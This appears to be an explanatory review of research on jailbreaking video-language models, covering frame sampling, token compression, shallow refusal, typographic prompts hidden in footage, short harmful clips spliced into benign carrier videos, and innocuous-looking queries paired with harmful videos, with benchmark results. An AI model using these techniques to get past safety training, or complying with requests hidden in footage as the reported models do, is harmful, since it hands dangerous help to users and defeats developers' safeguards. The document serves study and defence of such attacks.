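# Jailbreaking video-language models with harmful segments embedded in benign footage

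## How a video-language model reads footage and when it refuses

A video-language model is a language model that takes video frames and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to summarise lectures, search surveillance recordings and answer questions about clips. Papers also call them video LLMs, video MLLMs or video LVLMs. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse.

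In some jailbreaks, the attacker places a harmful segment in an innocuous video, called the carrier video. The segment shows harmful imagery or a harmful request in writing. The model's response depends partly on its safety training and partly on how much of the segment it receives.

### From footage to tokens

A two-minute cooking video recorded at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames, but the model receives only some of them, chosen by a process called frame sampling. Many models take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames regardless of the video's length. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) give 8, 16 and 32 as common numbers in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*. Other models take frames at a fixed rate, usually up to a cap. When the number is fixed, the gaps between sampled frames widen as the video gets longer, and a short harmful clip can fall into one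 of them.

*MEDit-Bench* (2026) and *VideoNet* (2026), two benchmarks of ordinary video tasks, list their settings for models from 2025 and 2026, and Google documents the default for its Gemini models. Those settings give the following counts for the cooking video.

| Model | Sampling | Frames from two minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | evenly spaced, 32 frames | 32 | *MEDit-Bench* |
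| InternVL3.5-8B | evenly spaced, at most 48 frames | 48 | *VideoNet* |
| Molmo2-4B, fine-tuned | 4 per second, at most 64 frames | 64 | *VideoNet* |
| GPT-5 | 1 per second | 120 | *MEDit-Bench* |
| Gemini (default) | 1 per second | 120 | Google |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 per second, at most 2,048 frames | 240 | *MEDit-Bench* |

InternVL3.5 appears twice because the two teams chose different frame caps. The frame count depends on whoever runs the model as well as on the model itself, so an attack result holds for a model at a particular sampling setting. GPT-5 is listed at 120 frames, but for videos over 80 seconds *MEDit-Bench* packed every four frames into one image.

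Since September 2026, some Gemini models have also been able to choose their own frames. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model searches the timeline and loads only the moments it needs to answer the question. Fixed-rate sampling is still the default, but in the new mode, whether a harmful segment reaches the model may depend on what the user asks.

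A visual encoder, a neural network, turns patches of each sampled frame into vectors, or lists of numbers. These become visual tokens, the counterpart of the word fragments that a language model reads. Frames and prompt share a token limit, so most systems compress the frames. In a typical case that Cao and colleagues describe, each frame's grid of tokens shrinks from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7, or from 196 tokens to 49. Compression most affects small details near the edge of the picture. Qwen3-VL similarly merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Gemini uses 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution, so the cooking video takes up either 30,960 or 7,920 visual tokens.

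A projector then maps the visual tokens into the space the language model uses to represent words, and the system joins them to the typed prompt in a single sequence. With *N* frames, *P* tokens per frame after compression and *L* tokens of prompt, the sequence has *N* × *P* + *L* tokens. For example, sixteen frames at 49 tokens each and a 20-token question make 804 tokens. Google advises developers to put the question after the video, so it often comes last. The question is a tiny part of the input, but Cao and colleagues argue that text tends to influence the model's answer more than the visual tokens do.

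### The first words of the answer

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Refusals usually appear in the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had mostly changed these opening tokens in chat models of that period. Given 330 harmful typed instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with an apology and a refusal. When they started the safety-trained models off on a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

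The opening of an answer still matters in current multimodal models. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) strengthen refusal by adjusting the model's internal activations. During generation, they do this only at the first token, because that token largely determines how the rest of the answer goes.

Newer training can act further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, at positions 20 to 100, suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, are also becoming more common. In a plain chat model, refusal has to be settled before the first token, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that in the four reasoning models it examined, the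 decision could form during the reasoning. On prompts where the outcome varied, the decision often formed in the first sentence for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and gradually for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal measure of refusal drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer begins. Most of this evidence comes from typed prompts, so it is only a guide to video models.

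### What refusal training covers

Developers teach refusal mainly by fine-tuning on example answers, some of which are refusals, and by preference training, which rewards the model for the better of several answers. Both methods require harmful inputs for training. Harmful text is easy to collect, but D'Incà and colleagues note that harmful images and videos are much harder to collect, so multimodal models inherit most of their refusal behaviour from the language model inside them. Video models also tend to be developed last, since developers usually build them from image models.

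The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a fine-tuning set of about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only and the rest pairing text with images or video. The developers discarded question-and-answer pairs that could generate harmful content. In a later stage, they trained the language model on text-only answers from a stronger model. The report's account of these stages mentions no refusal examples built on video, but this is weak evidence that none were used, because developers do not publish everything they do. Discarding harmful pairs keeps bad answers out of the training data but does not show the model how to respond to harmful footage.

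*SafeVid* (2025) introduced a dataset of 350,000 entries, each with a video, a question designed to draw out an unsafe answer, a preferred response and a rejected response. *SafeVid* first turned the videos into detailed written descriptions, then generated the questions from that text.

In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, Wang, He and colleagues assume that video is less safety-aligned than images because data are limited and training is difficult. They compare how models respond to images and videos but don't vary the training data, so they don't test this explanation. D'Incà and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates refusal from compliance on typed prompts. After they removed a component that all images share, the same direction also separated unsafe images from safe ones. Strengthening it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on a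 video jailbreak test by 59.4 percentage points, without any new safety training on video. These results suggest that refusal behavior learned from text carries over to video, but often too weakly to make the model refuse.

### Missing, omitting and helping

Suppose the cooking video contains four seconds of violence and the model answers without warning or refusing. This can happen in quite different ways, though the literature often treats it as one kind of failure.

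An omission is a response that fails to mention harmful content a human viewer plainly sees. The model may never have received the violent frames, because sampling skipped them. Or it may have received them but left them out of its answer, because compression blurred them or the language model gave them little weight. A test on harmless footage shows that these two causes can be separated. *Moment-Video* (2026) asked models about very brief events. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, so missing frames explain some of the errors. But at eight frames per second, human reviewers judged that the frames given to the open-weight models held enough evidence in 278 to 291 of 300 cases. On those cases, the models were right only 21.2% to 31.6% of the time.

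A model may also recognise what the footage shows and give harmful help anyway. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to label the content of harmful videos, and average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.5%. When the same kind of video came with an innocuous-looking question on the same topic, the models gave harmful answers 48.33% of the time on average. Because the labelling was a separate task, it shows that the models could recognise the footage, but not that they did so while giving the harmful answers.

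Strictly, only this last case is a jailbreak. An omission can do damage, for example by misleading a moderator who relies on the summary, but the model has not helped anyone do harm, and there may have been no request to refuse. The remedies also differ, since sampling more frames helps when the model never received the footage but not when it recognises a harmful request and complies. Skipping frames can even make a model look safer, because it cannot follow a harmful request that appears only in the skipped frames. The attack then fails for reasons unrelated to safety training.

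### Attack success and refusal

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test inputs that get a response judged harmful. The refusal rate is the share of inputs the model explicitly declines. Experiments produce thousands of answers, so a judge model, normally another language model, labels most of them, and judge models vary in accuracy.

Suppose a team runs 200 harmful inputs, and the judge model labels 90 answers as harmful, 40 as refusals and 70 as neither. The ASR is 90/200, or 45%, and the refusal rate is 40/200, or 20%. Subtracting the ASR from 100% gives 55%, well above the refusal rate, because it includes the 70 answers labeled as neither. Those answers might be vague, off-topic, or harmless descriptions of the video.

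Alongside the ASR of 48.33%, Zhang and colleagues report a refusal rate of only 14.22%, so more than a third of the answers were neither harmful nor refusals. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored failure to refuse and harmful output separately for 19 models. Amazon's Nova often failed to refuse but produced comparatively little harmful content, so judging it by refusals alone would overstate how dangerous it was.

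Papers also differ in how they define a refusal or a successful attack. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to score each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counts an attack as successful when the score passes a threshold. D'Incà and colleagues count refusals by matching answers against stock phrases such as "I am sorry", which can miss refusals that are worded unusually.

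### Black-box access and the origin of typographic prompts

Most of the attacks on video models assume black-box access, meaning the attacker controls the video and the typed prompt but sees only the answer, not the model's weights or internal activations. Cao and colleagues adopt a stricter version in which the attacker also cannot use repeated queries to improve the attack and knows nothing about the target's sampling rate.

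Much of the later video work derives from *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known black-box attacks on image models. The attack displays a harmful request as written text inside an image, known as a typographic prompt, and pairs it with a typed message that is innocuous by itself. On 500 harmful questions across ten topics, it reached an average ASR of 82.5% on six open models, substantially higher than the same questions achieved as plain text.

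The researchers attribute this to how developers assemble these models. The image encoder and projector had learned to give a word in a picture roughly the same meaning as the typed word, so the models could read the request and act on it. But the refusal training had dealt with typed requests. The researchers described the visual representations as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with those of text. The models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, are long out of date, so the 82.5% is no guide to 2026 systems, though the explanation has held up better.

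Video gives an attacker more ways to display a harmful request. The whole request can appear in every frame (full display), or successive parts of it can appear in successive frames (split display). Gong and colleagues had already tried something similar to split display with still images, dividing the picture for GPT-4V and GPT-4o into pieces that looked harmless separately. Wang and colleagues later tested a minimal change from image to video. They repeated a single FigStep-style image four times, gave the result to the model as a video, and compared the response with the one to the still image.

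## Short harmful clips that the model misses or leaves out of its answer

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues put violent, criminal or pornographic clips into ordinary videos and asked five open models whether the videos contained such material. In most conditions, the models answered "no" more than 90% of the time.

### Three ways of placing a clip

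The researchers drew 200 carrier videos from a public dataset and collected ten harmful clips in each category. For each category, they paired every carrier with a random clip and combined the two in three ways. The first replaced four seconds of the carrier, at a random point, with harmful footage. The second played the clip in the bottom-right corner of every frame, at a fifth of the frame's height and width. The third laid the clip over the whole picture at 50% opacity throughout. The researchers chose these settings so that a human viewer could plainly see the harmful footage.

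They then asked a direct question, such as whether the video contained violence. The omission rate is the share of altered videos for which the model answered "no". Each cell below gives the rates for violence, crime and pornography, in that order.

| Model | Replaced segment (%) | Corner inset (%) | Transparent overlay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 100 / 85 / 100 | 100 / 95 / 74 | 92 / 68 / 87 |
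| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97 / 74 / 41 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 100 / 78 / 100 | 98 / 73 / 65 | 90 / 61 / 78 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 98 / 94 / 100 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 95 / 84 / 99 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 95 / 98 / 100 | 96 / 97 / 100 | 90 / 95 / 100 |
| Average | 99 / 91 / 100 | 98 / 87 / 76 | 93 / 82 / 93 |

The models almost never reported the replaced segment. They differed most on pornographic insets, which LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B missed 41% of the time and two other models missed every time.

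All five models date from 2024, and hardware limits kept the researchers from testing larger ones. Each rate is also based on only ten harmful clips, so one clip that is hard to classify could affect about 20 of the 200 videos.

A "yes" did not always mean that the model had noticed the harmful clip. Cao and colleagues asked for details in some of these cases, and the model gave the wrong time range in all nine examples they printed. One video, less than two minutes long, showed a theft from 0:51 to 0:54. The model placed the crime at 59 minutes and described a woman talking in a hospital. The omission rates may therefore underestimate how much the models missed.

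Cao and colleagues propose three causes: sampling takes too few frames, compression destroys spatial detail, and the language model makes little use of the visual evidence when it writes the answer.

### The chance that sampling skips a clip

Suppose a model takes one frame every *D* seconds, and a clip of length *L*, shorter than *D*, starts at a random moment. The wait from the start of the clip to the next sampled frame is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *D*. If the wait is shorter than *L*, the model receives a frame of the clip. This happens with probability *L*/*D*, so the chance of missing the clip entirely is

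1 − *L*/*D*.

Cao and colleagues give the example of a model that takes 16 frames from a two-minute video. If these include the first and last frames, they are 8 seconds apart. The researchers point out that a 4-second harmful clip can fit between two frames. This happens only half the time, because 1 − 4/8 = 1/2. Otherwise, one of the 16 frames shows the harmful footage.

Sampling therefore explains less of the result than the example suggests. The omission rate for replaced segments averaged 97% across the five models. If sampling had hidden the clip in half of the videos, the models would have had to answer "no" for about 94% of the videos in which they did receive a harmful frame. This figure is only illustrative, because the carriers varied in length and the models sampled frames differently. In shorter carriers, sampling would miss the clip less often. In a one-minute video, 16 frames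 are about 4 seconds apart, so at least one nearly always falls within a 4-second clip.

The researchers also ran a simulation. They placed a segment covering 1% to 10% of a 2,000-frame video at a random point and drew 4, 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and counted how many drawn frames fell inside the segment. If *D* is the video's length divided by the number of drawn frames, the formula gives the following approximate chances of missing the segment entirely, for some of the segment lengths in that range.

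| Segment's share of the video | 4 frames | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 84% | 68% |
| 3% | 88% | 76% | 52% | 4% |
| 5% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Cao and colleagues emphasise a different result of the simulation, that the model receives few harmful frames even when it does not miss the segment. With 4 or 8 frames, no segment in the tested range contributed more than one. With 16 frames, the same was true of segments shorter than 6% of the video. With 32 frames and a segment longer than 8% of the video, the chance of catching three was only slightly above one half. The researchers argue that so few frames have little influence among the benign ones, but the simulation only counts frames and can't show whether a model would notice them.

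They also say the chance of complete omission grows exponentially with video length when the number of frames is fixed, but under the formula it rises quickly at first and then levels off as it approaches 100%.

### When more frames reach the model

At one frame per second, *D* is 1, and a 4-second clip contributes about four frames, however long the video is. Only a clip shorter than a second can fall between two frames. Cao and colleagues considered only clips longer than a second, so sampling at this rate would include at least one frame from every clip of the kind they studied.

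The guarantee no longer holds once a video is long enough to reach the model's frame cap. At two frames per second, Qwen3-VL reaches its limit of 2,048 frames after about 17 minutes. Over a two-hour video, its frames would be about 3.5 seconds apart, still close enough to catch a 4-second clip. Large video platforms often can't process that many frames. In *The Visual Bottleneck*, Zhang and Madikeri (2026) put the practical limit for their moderation systems at 8 to 16 frames per video, few enough that a short clip can still fall between them.

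A model may receive harmful frames and still not report them. According to the appendix to the omission study, LLaVA-Video samples one frame per second. If the researchers used that rate, the model received about four harmful frames from each video with a replaced segment, yet it still answered "no" 95% of the time on average. The researchers also tried sampling more densely, choosing frames by their relevance to the question, and checking frames with a separate image model, but omission rates stayed between 71% and 95%.

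Later work by the same group got better results from choosing frames by relevance. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, report that the best such method cut the average omission rate for a plain replaced segment from roughly 90% with evenly spaced frames to 16.7%. The method had a description of the harmful clip to search for, which a real moderator would usually lack. Still, the result supports the view that sampling causes much of the problem.

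*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) separates the two explanations in a related system, a safety checker for AI-generated video that inspects 8 of each clip's 97 frames. When the checker inspected every frame of 107 harmful clips it had passed, it caught 35, so sampling accounted for about a third of the misses. The other 72 still passed because the harm lay in the motion and no single frame crossed the checker's threshold. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, checked 29 such clips one frame at a time and flagged only 7.

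Extra frames can make answers worse. In *LazySloth* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.0% on one set of short clips at one frame per second but 11.5% when it received every frame, even though the clips fit within its input limit. A newer model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored about the same at every sampling rate. These were ordinary video tasks, and neither model is large.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a test of whether the 235-billion-parameter model could find one conspicuous frame inserted into a long video and answer a question about it. At one frame per second, the model succeeded every time in videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours. The omission study's results may therefore partly reflect its use of older, smaller models. Cao and colleagues did not test proprietary models but suspected that these had the same weakness, because they understood Gemini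 1.5 Pro to take 16 frames per video. Gemini now takes one frame per second by default, so that reason no longer applies.

Even with dense frames, the newest models still have difficulty judging when footage becomes dangerous. Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, gave six of them 31 frames from each five seconds of footage, mostly of road accidents, and asked whether to issue a warning. Half a second before the accident, human raters warned in 84% of clips, Kimi-K3.1-Pro in 59% and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL in 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 instead often warned too early, in 57% of clips a second before the hazard's annotated onset, compared with 25% for people. Spotting a developing accident is a different task from reporting violence already on screen, but gaps between frames can't explain either the missed warnings or the early ones.

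### Lost detail and weak use of visual evidence

The evidence for lost spatial detail comes from the corner inset, which appears in every frame, so frame sampling cannot miss it. The inset is a fifth of the frame's height and a fifth of its width, so it covers 4% of the picture. That corresponds to about two of the 49 tokens in a compressed 7 × 7 grid.

When Cao and colleagues enlarged the inset, the LLaVA-based models detected it more often, but VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video barely improved even when it reached 30% of the frame's height and width. In a separate test on 50 videos, LLaVA-Video's omission rate fell below 20% in all three categories only when the inset reached half the frame's height and width (a quarter of its area). This fits the compression account, but a larger inset is also more prominent, and the experiment did not vary the compression while keeping the inset fixed.

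The nearest thing to a baseline is the same test's 100% setting, where the inset fills the frame and the model in effect receives only the harmful clip. For crime, omission rates fluctuated as the inset grew from 60% to 100% of the frame's height and width. Some misses in this category may therefore be unrelated to placement, since a theft or an abduction can be hard to classify even when it fills the screen.

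The overlay tests the third proposed cause because it fills every frame, so neither gaps nor small size can hide it. The average omission rate was still between 76% and 100%, depending on the model. Raising the opacity from 30% to 70% made little difference to three of the models and helped the other two slightly. At 70% opacity, the lowest omission rate was still 42%. But the visual encoder itself might have trouble reading the unusual picture that two blended videos make.

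To address this, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video with its visual encoder, SigLIP, on the same altered videos, 100 benign and 100 harmful in each category. Both did well on benign videos, but the complete model identified far fewer of the harmful ones than the encoder did alone. The encoder's output evidently contained information that was missing from the model's answer.

This is the best evidence that the language model underuses what it receives, though it covers only one model. The pattern would also appear if the model tended to answer "no", since that answer is right for benign videos and wrong for harmful ones. Such a habit would still mean that the language model was overriding the visual evidence, but a change in wording or training might correct it without a change in architecture. However, the models still failed when the researchers asked them to describe any violent scenes.

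Moderation research suggests that the problem is on the visual side instead. Zhang and Madikeri trained models to locate policy violations in time and space from a few frames, and concluded that extracting visual features was the main bottleneck. Fine-tuning the language model helped little or made results worse. Locating a violation requires finer detail than answering "yes" or "no", so the two findings can both be true.

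### Omissions in free-form descriptions

A request for a summary, unlike a direct question, doesn't tell the model what to look for. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, measured what models leave out of open descriptions. Their benchmark had 17,210 videos, of which 11,476 broke platform rules. They split a human-corrected description of each video into events and marked the ones that made up the violation. A judge model then checked how many of these events appeared in each tested model's description of up to 150 words.

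Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned 55.1% of the violation events, GPT-4.1 mentioned 36.1%, and the open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B mentioned 13.0%. For the other events in the same rule-breaking videos, the rates were 42.5%, 32.8% and 12.0%. All three models left out many events of both kinds, but a slightly smaller share of the violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, which may have inflated its score.

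The ByteDance researchers trained their own 7-billion-parameter model on moderation data, and it mentioned 54.3% of the violation events. Its design follows the LLaVA-OneVision family, including evenly spaced frames and compressed tokens, but it uses a different language model. The comparison is therefore not exact, though the fourfold gap suggests that training matters a good deal. Cao and colleagues describe the three causes as flaws in the design of video models, and this result shows how much a model can improve while keeping most of that design.

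Refusals caused some of GPT-4.1's omissions. The researchers reported a refusal rate of 12.9%, and each refusal produced an empty description, which leaves a moderator without the evidence.

### Why an omission is not a jailbreak

The questions in the omission study were harmless, and the correct answer was "yes", not a refusal. The omission rates therefore do not show how the models would respond to a harmful request.

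Suppose instead that the 4-second segment displays a harmful request in writing and that the model samples one frame every 8 seconds. In half of the videos, the model never receives the request and can neither refuse nor follow it, so neither the ASR nor the share of videos in which the segment triggers a refusal can exceed 50%. If the attack works with probability *q* when the model receives the request, the overall ASR is *q* × *L*/*D*. An ASR of 40% would then mean that the attack worked in 80% of the videos in which the model received the request.

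When a developer increases the frame rate to reduce omissions, the model also receives hidden requests more reliably. The developer therefore needs refusal training that covers text and imagery inside the video.

### How well models understand the harmful footage they receive

*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,379 real videos, 92 seconds long on average, covering violence, hate, sexual exploitation, dangerous acts, misinformation and bullying. Each model received a transcript and 12 frames chosen at points where the picture changed noticeably. Sampling gaps matter much less in this setup because the frames would probably include an abrupt cut to harmful footage.

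Every video came with three multiple-choice questions. One was about evidence a viewer can see or hear directly, such as an assault or a slogan on screen. Another was about the clip's overall message, for instance that its editing ridicules the victim. The third required outside knowledge, such as the hateful meaning a gesture has in a particular community. Random guessing scores about 25%.

| | Observable evidence (%) | Meaning within the clip (%) | Reasoning beyond the clip (%) |
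|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 95.1 | 82.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 91.2 | 79.4 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 |

The best models of early 2026 were within about three points of people at identifying what was on screen, but about 30 points behind when the harm depended on context. The human scores come from trained annotators who knew the benchmark's policy, so an ordinary viewer might do worse.

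These scores are much better than the omission rates suggest, but the benchmark's task favours the models. The answer options name possible harms, and the benchmark contains no harmless videos, so a model that labelled every video harmful would not be penalised for false alarms. The videos were also selected for being harmful, whereas Cao and colleagues inserted a few seconds of harmful footage into harmless videos. A model that can identify an assault in a violent video might still miss a single frame of assault in a cooking video.

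The two 8-billion-parameter Qwen models received the same frames and transcripts, but the version that reasons before answering scored 18 points higher on questions about observable evidence. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the weaker version on the benchmark's training videos, which raised its score on those questions from 73.3% to 93.5%. Some of that gain may come from learning the question format. But the frames evidently contained enough evidence for a small model to answer most of the questions, so before fine-tuning the weaker version erred largely because it didn't use what it had received.

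None of the questions tested whether the models would refuse a harmful request about the footage.

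## Harmful footage paired with an innocuous question

Liu and colleagues built *Video-SafetyBench* to test refusal directly. It pairs each of 1,132 ten-second videos with two typed queries. The harmful query openly asks for something dangerous, illegal or abusive. The neutral query asks for the same thing but refers to the footage instead of naming the harmful part, so it looks innocuous by itself. Both queries use the same video, so any difference between the answers comes from the wording.

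### How the videos supply the missing meaning

The benchmark covers 13 categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy violations, weapons and false information about elections. Language models wrote about 80% of the harmful queries, and the researchers took or adapted the rest from existing safety datasets. A language model then produced a neutral version of each query by replacing only the harmful words.

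Video generators at the time often failed to turn an abstract request into a fitting scene, so the researchers worked in steps. GPT-4o described a scene, an image generator drew it, GPT-4o suggested a movement, and a video generator animated the picture. People checked the neutral query and the result of each step, and revised anything that did not convey the intended meaning.

The footage therefore fits the query closely, but it isn't always harmful in itself. *V-DEAL*, by Zhang and colleagues, summarizes one video as showing a person opening a first aid kit. Only the accompanying query makes it part of a harmful request. So a "harmful video" in this research can be quite different from the violent footage a moderator would want to flag.

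Each model received 16 evenly spaced frames, about one every 0.6 seconds, so sampling was unlikely to miss anything important. A judge model scored the answers without seeing the videos.

### Results for 24 models

Across 24 models, the average ASR was 39.1% with harmful queries and 67.2% with neutral ones. The ASR was higher with neutral queries for every model. The table shows 13 of the models.

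| Model | ASR, harmful query (%) | ASR, neutral query (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8 | 19.9 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9 | 23.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9 | 35.9 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 43.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4 | 61.9 | 39.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 29.5 | 67.8 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 28.4 | 68.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 68.7 | 33.5 |
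| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 31.9 | 73.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.3 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25.4 | 78.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 67.0 | 79.9 | 12.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 77.7 | 84.5 | 6.8 |

The gap was small for both the Claude models and LLaVA-Video-7B, but for different reasons. The Claude models rarely gave harmful answers to either kind of query, although the neutral wording still multiplied their ASR by about 2.5 to 3. LLaVA-Video-7B already complied with most openly harmful queries, which left little room for an increase.

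Larger models were not reliably safer. With neutral queries, ASR rose slightly with size in the Qwen2.5-VL family and hardly changed between the two InternVL2.5 models. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models follow complex instructions better and so comply more readily, even when the instruction implies harm. However, the larger version of LLaVA-Video had a lower ASR than the smaller one with both kinds of query.

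The averages also include some fairly mild requests. The category with the highest ASR was legal, medical and financial advice given without a professional's review, at 73.7% with harmful queries and 80.2% with neutral ones. Many developers don't train their models to refuse such requests. Without this category, the averages would still be about 36% and 66%. For violent crime, ASR rose from 17.4% with harmful queries to 46.7% with neutral ones.

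All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages don't show how the newest systems would perform. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training for visual input lags behind safety training for text. That would explain the gap, but neutral queries are also indirect, and a model might refuse indirect requests less often even in plain text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to replace the footage with a written description and ask the same neutral query.

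### Four combinations of query and video

Zhang and colleagues studied the gap in six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 5,020 videos from three benchmarks and gave each model eight evenly spaced frames per video. They tested harmful and neutral queries, each with and without the video. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as harmful, safe or a refusal. Each cell in the table below gives the ASR followed by the refusal rate.

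| Model | Harmful query, no video (%) | Neutral query, no video (%) | Harmful query, video (%) | Neutral query, video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.5 / 83.0 | 3.5 / 91.3 | 33.6 / 56.0 | 59.1 / 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.5 / 77.0 | 8.3 / 57.2 | 27.4 / 61.9 | 42.7 / 19.8 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 9.6 / 81.5 | 12.8 / 22.3 | 34.0 / 53.8 | 36.1 / 19.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9.0 / 82.7 | 10.3 / 35.5 | 35.7 / 53.1 | 49.1 / 10.1 |
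| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 24.7 / 64.9 | 22.4 / 6.7 | 20.2 / 69.5 | 47.8 / 19.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 16.9 / 73.2 | 17.1 / 35.8 | 64.2 / 24.0 | 55.2 / 2.9 |
| Average | 14.2 / 77.0 | 12.4 / 41.5 | 35.8 / 53.0 | 48.3 / 14.2 |

With the video present, changing the query from harmful to neutral raised the average ASR from 35.84% to 48.33% and cut the refusal rate from 53.05% to 14.22%. Answers that the judge model labelled safe replaced most of the lost refusals, and their share grew from about 11% to 37%. The drop in refusals alone would therefore exaggerate how much more dangerous the answers became.

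Only MiniCPM-V-4.5 had a higher ASR with the harmful query than with the neutral one. It refused 73.2% of harmful queries without a video but only 24.0% with one, so hidden intent can't be its main weakness. Four other models also refused openly harmful queries less often when a video was attached. On average across all six models, adding the video to a harmful query raised ASR by 21.6 points, and then making the query neutral raised it by another 12.5. The researchers did not pair the harmful queries with harmless videos, so it isn't clear whether the harmful content caused the first increase or any video would have.

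The size of the gap between harmful and neutral queries also depends on the test. Three models appear in both studies. Neutral queries raised ASR for Qwen2-VL-7B by 27.6 points on *Video-SafetyBench* and 25.5 in *V-DEAL*, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 33.5 and 15.3, and for InternVideo2.5-8B by 26.4 and 2.1. The two studies used different judge models and numbers of frames, and only about a fifth of the videos in *V-DEAL* come from *Video-SafetyBench*.

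Many of the other videos contain writing. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second benchmark, which has three kinds of video: generated footage, a harmful phrase shown one word at a time, and footage followed by the written phrase. The third benchmark is *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), whose video-only items consist of text on screen. These items and the three kinds of video in the second benchmark appear to form four sets of 972, which together with the 1,132 videos from *Video-SafetyBench* add up to exactly 5,020. If so, about 39% of the "harmful videos" show only writing and another 19% end with it, and *V-DEAL*'s results would be for a mixture of harmful footage and typographic prompts.

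### What the text-only control measures

The neutral queries without a video should show how models respond to the innocuous wording alone. Qwen2-VL-7B "refused" 91.3% of them, more than the 83.0% it refused when the harm was stated openly. It is hard to see why safety training would make a model refuse the innocuous version more often. MiniCPM-o-4.5 refused only 6.7% of the neutral queries.

The missing video is a more likely reason, because the queries refer to footage and a model given none may reply that it cannot see any. That reply declines the request without judging its safety, so GPT-4o-mini could reasonably have labelled it either as a refusal or as safe. Differences in how models phrase such replies might account for much of the spread from 6.7% to 91.3%.

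*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a labelling method that would help here. One call to a judge model checks whether an answer shows awareness of the hazard, and a second checks whether it withholds the requested help. An answer that withholds help without showing awareness counts as a "blind refusal". A complaint about a missing video would probably count as one too, rather than as evidence of caution.

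The judge model in *V-DEAL* labels each response from its text alone, without the query or the video. It could therefore miss a list of ordinary-looking steps that is dangerous only because of the object in the footage, or mislabel a factual description of violence as harmful help. Even without a video, it labelled answers to 12.4% of the neutral queries as harmful, so some of the 48.33% may not depend on the footage.

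### Whether the models understood the footage

Zhang and colleagues used their labelling task to test whether poor understanding caused the harmful answers. The task was to identify how many people were visible, whether the scene was indoors, whether there was a weapon and whether people were in physical contact. Every model averaged above 81%, and four averaged above 93%. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored lowest, counting people correctly only 38.9% of the time but scoring above 93% on the other three questions.

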